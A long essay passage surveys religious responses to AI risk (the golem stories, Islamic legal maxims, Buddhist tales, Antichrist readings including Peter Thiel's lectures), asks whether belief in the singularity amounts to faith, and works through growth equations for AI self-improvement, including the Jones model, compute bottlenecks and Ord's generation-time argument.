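Herzfeld's argument is strongest against people who want AI to be a companion. It is less relevant to a machine that needs nothing from people except their computers. But it suggests a problem for anyone who hopes a superintelligence will look after humanity. If she is right, people couldn't rely on its affection, only on how its makers had designed it.

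John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist, is more alarmed than either. In *2084* (2020), he compares the promise that technology will turn people into gods with the serpent's promise to Eve that she would be like God. Lennox thinks Christians already have the true version of the story, in which God became a man and people receive eternal life by trusting him. He doubts that machines will be conscious, but he takes the use of AI for surveillance and control seriously, and he connects it with the New Testament's prophecies of a final world ruler. His fear therefore has two sources, and the evidence about surveillance can persuade people who don't believe the prophecies.

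### The golem, the trust and the tiger

In a story from the Babylonian Talmud, the sage Rava creates an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man and, when he does not answer, tells him to return to his dust. The passage doesn't condemn Rava. Just before the story, Rava says the righteous could create a world if they wished, so making such a being is more a sign of holiness than an offence against God.

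Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether an artificial man could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He concluded that it could not, because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a being that could be of such use. By the same reasoning, switching off a machine is not murder.

Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, recorded a more frightening version. Their ancestor Elijah of Chelm made a golem, as such creatures came to be called, and brought it to life with a parchment bearing the name of God. It kept growing stronger, until Elijah feared that it would destroy the world. He tore the parchment from its forehead and the golem crumbled to dust, but it scratched his face in the struggle. This is much nearer to the modern fear than Rava's story, because the maker can still stop his creation but may soon be unable to, although the golem doesn't build better golems. In 1965, the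 year of Good's paper, the historian Gershom Scholem spoke at the dedication of an Israeli computer that he had suggested naming after the golem. He ended by telling the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

Muslim writers on technology often begin with responsibility. In the Quran, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and humanity accepts it. The verse ends by calling humanity unjust and ignorant. People therefore hold a responsibility they are not very fit for, and they cannot pass it to something they have made. A commander who lets a machine choose the targets, for example, still has to answer for the deaths.

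Islamic law also has maxims for deciding under uncertainty, which Ottoman jurists collected in their civil code of the 1870s. One is that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits. Applied to AI, this favours delay, since even a cure for cancer would not justify a serious danger to everyone. But the jurists also held that certainty does not give way to doubt, and that the law should follow what commonly happens rather than what rarely does. A Muslim who thinks an intelligence explosion far-fetched could cite these maxims against the first. Which maxims should guide the decision therefore depends largely on how probable an explosion is, and that has to be judged on other grounds.

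The closest religious parallel to the problem of control is Buddhist. In one of the Jataka tales, stories of the Buddha's earlier lives, a student named Sanjiva learns a spell that raises the dead but not the one that reverses it. He shows off to his friends by reviving a dead tiger, and it kills him. The Buddha applies the story to a king who had helped a wicked man gain power, rather than to inventions, so its lesson is closer to Leo's concern than to Good's.

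The Buddha also taught that intention makes an action good or bad. For a Buddhist, it therefore matters a great deal whether developers build AI out of greed or fear of their rivals, or out of a wish to relieve suffering. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to AI itself. It describes intelligence in terms of how much an agent can care about, and proposes as a model the bodhisattva, who vows to become enlightened for the sake of all beings. On this view, a mind with that purpose would always have a reason to grow, and its growth would be good for others.

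That is an attractive goal for designers, and a more hopeful picture than Peters's, but the paper does not show that intelligent systems tend towards it. Christiano's account of training suggests that present methods reward something much narrower. Traditional Buddhists also expect worlds to arise and pass away over vast periods of time. They need not see human extinction as the defeat of a divine plan, though they would have good reason to grieve at the suffering it caused.

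### The Antichrist and the end of the world

Some Christians believe the Bible foretells a role for AI. In the Book of Revelation, a beast deceives the world, gives breath to an image so that it can speak, and stops anyone without its mark from buying or selling. A talking machine connected to a digital payment system fits this description fairly well, but earlier technologies have fit it too. In *When Your Money Fails* (1981), the American writer Mary Stewart Relfe connected the mark with supermarket barcodes. An interpretation that fits each new technology is weak evidence about any of them. Interpretations by Muslim preachers who find AI in the sayings about the Dajjal, a one-eyed deceiver expected before the last day, are weak evidence for the same reason.

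Kingsnorth's alarm about a hostile spirit behind AI is less tied to particular verses. He thinks Christians should respond as ascetics, some by giving up digital technology altogether and others by deciding what they won't use and keeping to that decision. Nobody could test whether there is a spirit behind AI. But his advice has value even if he is wrong about the spirit, because people can have good reasons to resist a technology that takes up more and more of their lives.

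The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, reversed the usual reading in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. In recordings that reporters obtained, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world. Thiel said that people in the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that a twenty-first-century Antichrist would want to stop science. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

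Thiel's reasoning is partly secular. He argues that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI might all destroy civilization, and that frightened people will follow a leader who promises to prevent it. If any country could build the dangerous technology, the leader would need authority over every country. In his view, a government that could stop research everywhere would be a tyranny with no outside power to resist it. Thiel connects this with the apostle Paul's warning that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He also cites Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers worldwide surveillance and stronger global government as ways to survive a technology that would let small groups destroy civilization.

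Thiel thinks the technologies can do harm. He sees both a final war and a world state as real dangers and wants a path between them. His fear is not based on superhuman AI. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that he expected AI to be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. When Douthat asked whether Thiel's own companies might be building the tools that the Antichrist would use, Thiel said he obviously didn't think so. The question was reasonable, since a world government would need software to keep track of people, and Palantir sells governments software for searching and combining data.

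The history of nuclear weapons gives Thiel's argument only limited support. After 1945 many people thought only a world government could prevent nuclear war. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with control over all dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union refused. Countries later settled for treaties and inspectors. Fear of extinction lasted for decades without producing a world state. Thiel could answer that software is easier to hide than a reactor, so controlling it would have to be more intrusive. But the most powerful AI systems still need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find.

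The measures researchers asked for in the Cambridge warning also fall far short of a world state. Thiel gives a good reason to be careful about remedies, but he has not shown that the danger is unreal, because a tyrant can exploit a well-grounded fear as easily as a groundless one.

### Which of these fears need an intelligence explosion

Suppose that AI stopped improving tomorrow. Most of the religious objections would survive.

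| Ground | What people fear | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Idolatry | People give a machine the trust they owe to God | No |
| Human dignity | People value one another only for what they can do | No |
| Concentrated power | A few people use AI to dominate the rest | No, but an explosion would make it worse |
| End-time prophecy | A final deceiver or tyrant uses AI, or the fear of it | Usually not |

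So even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, that would do little to reassure Leo. An explosion would make the most difference to the worry about concentrated power. If the leading company pulled as far ahead as Ord fears, its owners could acquire more power than any industrialist had in 1891. Thiel's version of prophecy is unusual because it requires only that people believe in the danger, so his Antichrist could come to power through fear of an explosion that never happened.

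The evangelical letter to Trump and the story of the golem of Chelm express a further fear, that people will lose control of what they have made. This fear does assume machines far more capable than today's. It doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion, but faster progress would leave people less time to work out how to stop the machines. Believers who hold this fear have to rely on the same growth equations and measurements as everyone else to judge how fast AI will improve.

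## Whether belief in the singularity is itself a kind of faith

Secular people who expect a singularity usually say that they rely on such equations and measurements. Some critics think they rely on faith, and that the singularity is an old religious hope restated in technical terms. People often say this as an insult, but Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026), a podcast episode about the AI race, is more neutral and presents both accelerationists and "doomers" as having belief systems. Scholars have also compared belief in the singularity with religion in detail.

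### Old hopes in new books

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same three elements in popular books about robots and AI. "Apocalyptic" comes from the Greek word for "revelation", and the historian Domenico Agostini explains in a TribLive story that people in the ancient world did not think of apocalypses as negative.

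Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the Book of Revelation with books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Revelation, evil makes good people suffer, but God will soon defeat it and build a new kingdom. For Kurzweil and Moravec, the problem is the human body, which makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They expect evolution to solve this soon, because machines will surpass human intelligence and people will copy their minds into them. People will have robotic bodies at first and virtual ones later. They also expect uploaded minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

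Geraci thinks Moravec and Kurzweil inherited this pattern from their culture, although they reject the God of the Bible. He contrasts them with Japan, where religious people have welcomed robots without expecting them to end history. In 1928 some Japanese offered prayers to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture, and Shinto priests later performed rituals when factories installed their first robots.

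Whether belief in the singularity counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses that of the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. The more extreme hopes for AI fit this definition, but so does almost any serious argument about how people differ from machines or apes, including the arguments of sceptics.

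Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil's timetable with Lindsey's stage by stage. In Lindsey's version, Christ lifts believers into the sky, followed by seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace. Christ then loosens the atoms of the galaxy and puts them back together as a new heaven and earth. In Kurzweil's version, technology accelerates, people upload their minds, and after the singularity intelligence spreads until it fills the universe. Kurzweil also discusses a counterpart to the rapture, a suggestion that advanced civilizations leave this universe for one they have made.

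Cole-Turner also looked at two other bestselling evangelicals, who are much less like Kurzweil. Rick Warren calls speculating about when Christ will return futile. Rob Bell sees heaven and hell mainly as conditions people create, and doubts that a loving God would condemn billions to hell. So Kurzweil's detailed schedule resembles the timelines of one kind of popular Christianity, which many Christians doubt as much as secular readers do.

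### What a likeness can show

The comparison with faith fits hope for the singularity better than fear of it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion contains no disgust with the body, no uploading and no promise of eternal life. It also relies on greater minds designing still greater ones. Religious writers often imagined minds greater than human ones, but seldom this further step. When one commentator collected theological forerunners of the singularity, Chalmers noticed that very few involved a recursive intelligence explosion.

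In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot finds six stages in traditional stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. The AI version begins with imperfect bodies and ends with an age of abundance, if a few researchers solve the alignment problem in time. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

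That conclusion doesn't follow. Thelot combines the views of people who disagree into one story. The flawed body and the utopia come mostly from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The pattern also fits too many things. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, there would be a warning, a time of dread, a threat to everyone and perhaps a rescue. People would still judge the danger by checking the asteroid's orbit, even though the situation resembled the Book of Revelation.

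The resemblance between belief in the singularity and religious faith can be a reason to check the evidence more carefully. Geraci observes in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* that intelligent machines in fiction inspire both fear and attraction, much as the theologian Rudolf Otto said the holy does. People may therefore find a story about a godlike machine more convincing than its evidence warrants. But something that inspires awe can also be dangerous, as volcanoes are.

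Moynihan accepts that there are deep similarities to religious thought but still thinks the risks are real. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God has chosen to do from the far wider range of things God could do. AI researchers similarly distinguish a superintelligence that respects human interests from all the others that might exist. Yet Moynihan thinks human extinction is a modern idea, and in one way the opposite of an apocalypse, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction would end that order and the universe would continue with nobody left to care.

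### Where the belief came from

A more serious objection is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because of where it came from. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but once they learn that the clock has stopped, they no longer have any reason to trust the reading. If people expect a singularity only because Christianity taught their culture to expect an end of history, their belief is in the same position.

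The German philosopher Karl Löwith made a similar argument in 1949 about the whole modern idea of progress, which he considered Christian eschatology in secular form and therefore illegitimate. Moynihan prefers Hans Blumenberg's 1964 reply that people came to see history as their own work because the promised end kept failing to arrive. In Blumenberg's view, the idea of progress then took over a role that Christianity had left empty. The idea was reasonable, but people stretched it when they expected it to reveal history's final purpose. Moynihan sees the same danger with AI. Concern about powerful machines may be sound, but the expectation that a well-designed superintelligence would settle every question for good may be left over from religion.

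Growing out of religious hope or fear undermines a belief only if the person would have held it whatever the evidence. A good test is therefore whether believers in the singularity change their minds when the evidence changes. Those who suspect their own motives can re-examine the arguments.

Some people clearly revise their views about the singularity in response to evidence, as Patel and Christiano did after AI's successes in mathematics. Kurzweil is harder to judge. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for more than 25 years, which could mean either that he has ignored the evidence or that progress has matched his projections. His forecasts about living indefinitely are more suspect, because he badly wants them to be true and the evidence for them is much weaker.

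Fear of death may help explain why people hope to upload their minds, but it hardly explains why anyone would expect AI to kill everybody. People have other motives for expecting that. Giving a warning makes a person important, and it can be flattering to think that one lives at the most decisive moment in history. But people whose warnings are correct can just as easily have these motives.

Geraci's own research suggests the technology did not depend on the faith. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books Geraci calls apocalyptic. He found belief in the singularity more common in AI than in robotics, and it has since spread to the heads of leading AI companies. Their hopes may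 well affect what they build and how fast. But hope cannot make a program solve a mathematical problem it would otherwise get wrong, so people who don't share the hope can check the results. Geraci says these ideas influence public debate whether or not their predictions are accurate.

People can have motives for disbelief too. If no explosion is coming, people can stop worrying and companies can avoid expensive rules. Programmers may want to think that no machine could do their job, and someone who believes in an immaterial soul has a reason to doubt that a machine could match a human mind. Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the singularity, accused sceptics of starting from the intuition that humans are special and looking for arguments afterwards. He pointed out that scientists had already overturned other such beliefs, including the idea that humans are separate from the animal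 kingdom. This debunking argument has the same weakness as the one against believers. Some people do doubt AI because they want humans to be special, but their motive is not evidence about whether returns on AI research will diminish.

### Bringsjord's two tests

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician, asked what grounds people have for believing in the singularity. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) began with claims that are "weighty and unseen". Such a claim directly implies that a being exists, or an event occurs, that is momentous by nearly any measure and that nobody can yet see. In the full 2012 version, written with Paul Bello, they added that the event must be remote in time. Their main examples were the miracles in the Christian creeds, but they thought the singularity clearly belonged among them. To keep the argument simple,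 they took "the singularity" to mean only the arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

They recognised three views of when someone should believe such a claim:

- A rationalist requires a deductive argument. The strictest rationalists require a proof, while moderate ones accept an argument that makes the conclusion evident.
- An empiricist requires direct perception of the being or event.
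- A fideist thinks people should believe without evidence, or even against it.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" argues that the belief fails the rationalist test because Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain. It is logically possible that human minds can compute things no ordinary computer can, while AI and the process of building it stay within the limits of ordinary computers. AI could then never reach the human level. The premise could therefore be false, and an argument is no more certain than its least certain premise. The belief fails the empiricist test because nobody has perceived a superintelligence. What people could perceive in 2011 seemed to count against one, since a "sharp toddler" could still make a mockery of any computer that tried to hold a conversation. The paper concludes that believers are fideists, people who believe on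 faith, even if the singularity does eventually happen, which it does not rule out.

Chalmers answered a related argument by Bringsjord in several ways. He saw little reason to think human minds exceed the limits of ordinary computers. If they do, some natural process in the brain must make this possible, and engineers might use the same process in a machine. If they don't, everyone from the dullest person to Einstein falls within those limits, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think Einstein was close to them.

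The tests themselves are a bigger problem, because they would also class well-supported predictions as faith. Seismologists expect a great earthquake in California within the next century or so. It would be momentous, it lies in the future, nobody has seen it, and nobody can prove that it will happen. Yet seismologists are not fideists, because they have measured the strain along the faults and studied the traces of past earthquakes. A framework limited to proof, perception and blind faith leaves out this kind of evidence. Bringsjord could reply that the case for an earthquake is strong enough to satisfy a moderate rationalist. But then a good enough argument from evidence could justify belief in the singularity too, and the dispute is about how good the evidence is.

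Vinge made a similar point in a reply published with the 2012 paper. He thought pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics, and that planners who cannot run an experiment on the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He admitted that some people involved might be "somewhat fideistic", but he didn't mind, because entrepreneurs with no faith in their projects would produce fewer innovations. This is a good defence of inventors who risk only their own money, but a poor one of anyone whose project might endanger everybody else.

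Bringsjord's argument also applies much less to fear than to confident belief. Bringsjord and Bringsjord quote the New Testament's definition of faith as "being sure of what we hope for". Hinton is not sure that AI will destroy humanity, and he does not hope it will. An unlikely danger can justify precautions if it is bad enough, and the 2012 paper expressly set aside cases in which high stakes give someone a reason to believe.

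### What religious readers object to

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that belief in the singularity resembles fideism, which they consider the lowest kind of religion. They don't equate "religious" with "irrational", and they point out that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, all religious men, thought fideism was little better than wishful thinking.

Other critics are less careful, and many believers object to the use of "religious" as an insult. When the apostle Paul wrote to the Corinthians about the resurrection, he mentioned more than 500 witnesses and said that most of them were still alive. In 1870 the First Vatican Council taught that people can know by reason that God exists. These are appeals to evidence and reason, even if they fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts fideism with natural theology, the long tradition of arguing for God's existence.

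Religion also involves practices, not only predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reason and Religious Commitment* describes a religious person as someone who joins in a tradition's practices and organises a life around its goals, often while doubting its doctrines. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion don't live this way, though Kurzweil, who takes pills daily, comes closer. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion, but thinks it is compatible with religious views.

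The philosopher James Ross argues that practical wisdom requires people to form the convictions that shape their lives on much less than proof. People do this when they choose a career or a spouse. If Ross is right, neither a Christian nor a transhumanist should be much embarrassed by a lack of proof. But a forecast offered as a reason to regulate everyone else needs more support than a conviction that guides one's own life, because other people are entitled to ask why they should accept it.

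### Whether the verdict still holds

Bringsjord and Bringsjord counted the failure of machines at conversation as evidence against the singularity. Computers now hold long and fluent conversations about almost anything, although a toddler still learns to talk from far less language than they need. By the same reasoning, this success must count at least a little in the singularity's favour. The 2012 paper also proposed a milestone, a computer that could write a program from a mathematical description of what the program should do. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic.

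This progress doesn't show that people who believed in 2012 had good reasons then, since a guess can turn out to be right. But people who believe now can point to measurements of how much research AI does and how fast AI systems are improving. Someone who concludes from these measurements that AI will keep speeding up its own development may be wrong, but holds an ordinary belief based on evidence. "Fideist" still describes anyone who would keep believing even if the measurements came to count against the belief. Patel's forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years is not fideist by this standard, because everyone will be able to see by the end of 2028 whether it has failed.

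*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) separates the serious arguments from "pulp" singularities, which are not scientific hypotheses. Kurzweil's claim that the universe will wake up probably belongs with the pulp, since it is hard to say what anyone would observe if it were false.

His claim that people will survive as uploads has a similar problem. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is a pattern, so an accurate copy is as good as the original. But if a clinic made two copies of the same woman, both would remember her childhood and insist that they were her, although they would plainly be two different people. A single copy would insist just as firmly, whether or not the woman had survived. No test of the copy's memory or behaviour could show whether she had, so anyone who underwent the procedure hoping to live forever would be acting on something very like faith.

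How a superintelligence would treat people is a different kind of uncertainty. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but those systems have reasons to behave well that a superintelligence may lack, so the decisive evidence might come too late to be useful.

The claim that self-improvement will keep accelerating is easier to test, because each new generation of AI provides more evidence. But an accelerating curve and one that levels off can fit a few years of data about equally well, so choosing between them also requires a theory of how self-improvement works.

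## Whether self-improvement would speed up: the mathematics

Most theories of self-improvement start from a single equation. Let A stand for the capability of an AI system. If AI does the research, the speed at which A rises, which mathematicians write as dA/dt, depends on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement, and most of the mathematical dispute about an intelligence explosion is about the size of r. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips.

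### Three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement as a proportion of what already exists:

growth rate = kA^(r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the power of A is zero, so the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Capability still increases without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

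More exactly, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

| Exponent r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 42 months | 242 months |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. This takes less than six years with an exponent of 1.2 and about twenty years with 0.8. At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about seven years and nine months, when the equation reaches a mathematical singularity. Any exponent above 1 eventually leads to a singularity.

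### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is greater than 0 and represents how much harder ideas become to find as A rises, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β is 0.4, the growth rate for a fixed number of researchers falls by about 24 per cent each time A doubles.

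With a fixed number of researchers, Jones's equation does not allow even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population had too. AI would make the supply of researchers depend on the technology itself. Let A now measure efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. If AI does all the research, then

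L = CA

A company that doubles A can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

because multiplying powers of A means adding their exponents. If C stays constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is greater than 1, and growth accelerates, exactly when λ is greater than β.

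With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency adds researchers, which raises the growth rate by about 52 per cent, and uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it by about 24 per cent. Since 1.52 × 0.76 is about 1.15, the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent. If β were 0.8 instead, the exponent would be 0.8, and the growth rate would fall with each doubling even if AI did all the research.

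Readers of the technical papers may find the notation confusing. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the ratio λ/β in their 2025 paper, which Forethought extended in its model of a software explosion. This r passes 1 at the same point as the exponent, but their values otherwise differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and r is 1.5.

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the example of an economy to explain why it has to exceed 1 for growth to speed up. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output and people reinvest 2 of them, so that inputs grow by 1 per cent. When inputs reach 400, the same growth rate takes 4 units of reinvestment. If people still reinvest a tenth of output, output must have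 doubled to 40 to keep growth steady, and more than doubled for growth to speed up.

### More researchers or better ones

Applying Jones's equation to AI depends on letting A measure efficiency. This makes the calculation possible, because people can count how many copies of a system a computer runs, while nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. But Ord points out that the result models a "labour explosion", in which artificial researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

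Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same assumption, that only the total amount of labour matters, too generous. That assumption implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The two objections apply to different stages of AI development. Ord discusses models in which AI can already do research as well as people, so extra copies are useful even if they are no more intelligent, and greater intelligence helps further. Tadepalli starts earlier, when AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. Extra copies are then much less useful, because none of them can do the remaining tasks.

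In Tadepalli's model, two things therefore have to improve. One is efficiency, the work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform. The other is capability, the share of tasks it can perform at all. Growth keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

A 1 per cent improvement in the technology raises efficiency by η per cent and cuts by μ per cent the share of tasks that only people can do. The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is again λ > β.

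The capability condition is easiest to understand when σ is 0, meaning that research needs every task in fixed proportions. If only people can do 10 per cent of the work, even unlimited AI can't raise output above ten times what people could achieve alone. If the human share falls to 5 per cent, the ceiling rises to twenty times. When σ is one half, tasks can partly replace one another, and the ceilings are a hundred and four hundred times. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking quickly, but it never has to reach zero. Acceleration could therefore continue without what Ball calls strong recursion, in which AI develops its successor entirely by itself.

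Greater capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, a company has to spread the same computers over more kinds of work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among artificial researchers. The rate of progress eventually depends on whichever improves more slowly, capability or efficiency.

### When computing power runs short

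AI research also requires experiments, which use computing power. If a company has a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of artificial researchers halves the computing power each has for experiments. Forethought allows for this with a further exponent, α, which measures how much labour contributes to research compared with computing power. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λα − β. If labour and computing power matter equally, α is one half, and the exponent in the earlier example falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If the first doubling still took 12 months, ten doublings would then take about 167 months instead of 70.

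This version assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with less and less effect. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. If such substitution has a limit, research output has a ceiling that no number of artificial researchers can raise. Near that ceiling, additional AI labour no longer speeds up research, and the exponent falls to 1 − β, which is 0.6 in the example. Each doubling then takes about a third longer than the last.

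Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace computing power and got opposite results from two models. Labour replaced computing power easily in the simpler model, but hardly at all in the one that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. If the second estimate is right, a software explosion would soon stall without more chips.

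One reply is that software kept improving even though companies have never been able to run many more of these largest experiments, which grew as the companies bought more chips. This is a fair point, but Forethought also gives a reason why the past may be too favourable a guide. Each increase in scale has let researchers look for methods that work only at that scale, and the first to look could find the easiest ones. With a fixed number of chips, there would be no new scales to search.

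More chips may arrive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add loops in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power and data. Davidson and colleagues think AI-driven chip design and chip production are each more likely than software to sustain acceleration alone. The loops also reinforce each other, because their returns ratios add up. If software had a ratio of 0.8 and chip design 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they would reach 1.3.

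These loops are slower because a chip factory takes years to build. A shortage of computing power is therefore a better reason to expect a slow explosion than no explosion.

### Growth spurts

In the simplest models λ and β never change, so a process that accelerates today accelerates forever. Cunningham and colleagues let the strength of each loop vary, and they think AI is likely to produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, progress on that one may accelerate sharply, but the total cost will only halve even if the cost of that process falls to zero.

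Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. A spurt is most likely on work that AI can check with little computation, such as the gains in speed and cost that Narayanan described. New model designs are much harder to check, because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a design works.

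Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The research abilities could accelerate while the others grew at their old pace. This gives mathematical form to the doubt about whether the gains Patel expects in AI research would spread.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential ends in a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the speed of improvement is A log(A) instead of a power of A, growth is faster than any exponential, but A remains finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

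Even Kurzweil preferred this form. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, he said it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord argues that we should expect growth of this kind, even without exactly the right formula, because improvement comes in steps. Someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next. Suppose A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A². If improvement is continuous, A reaches infinity at time 1. If each system instead takes one unit of time to build the next, A is only 2 at time 1. It then grows extremely fast, to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite number of steps.

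Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. A mathematical singularity is possible only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the simplest example in 1985. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years and that AI takes over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the artificial researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

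2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until year 4 equals the length of the doubling that just ended. The total therefore never passes four years, although the number of doublings before then has no limit. Solomonoff left out both duplication and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so in Jones's equation λ is 1, β is 0 and the exponent is 2. The doubling times in Bostrom's example approach the same pattern.

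Hans Moravec later showed that speeds don't have to double each time to produce a singularity. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the second works twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. But if the second works four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

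Ord generalises this into a theorem that a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and A must grow beyond every limit as the generations continue. Improvements of almost any size meet the second condition. Even adding 1 to A each generation is enough, because A will eventually pass any given number. The Zeno condition is much harder to meet, and even enormous improvements in each generation can't make up for failing it.

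The prediction of infinite speed fails whenever the generation time has a minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then increases about 4,000-fold each year. If the minimum is six months instead, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed then quadruples each year.

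A minimum generation time removes the infinity, but how much safety it provides depends on how long that minimum is. Ord thinks loops that already take only seconds would soon run out of improvements unless the slower parts of the process, such as training, also changed.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in a finite time. Ord gives good reason to doubt that such growth will happen, but that is no reason to doubt that AI might quickly become far more capable than people.

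### What a run of data cannot show

A company that measures its own progress for a few years to settle the matter could find a rising growth rate even if no singularity is coming, though many people would take the rise as a sign of one. Suppose the growth rate of some measure, A, is 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

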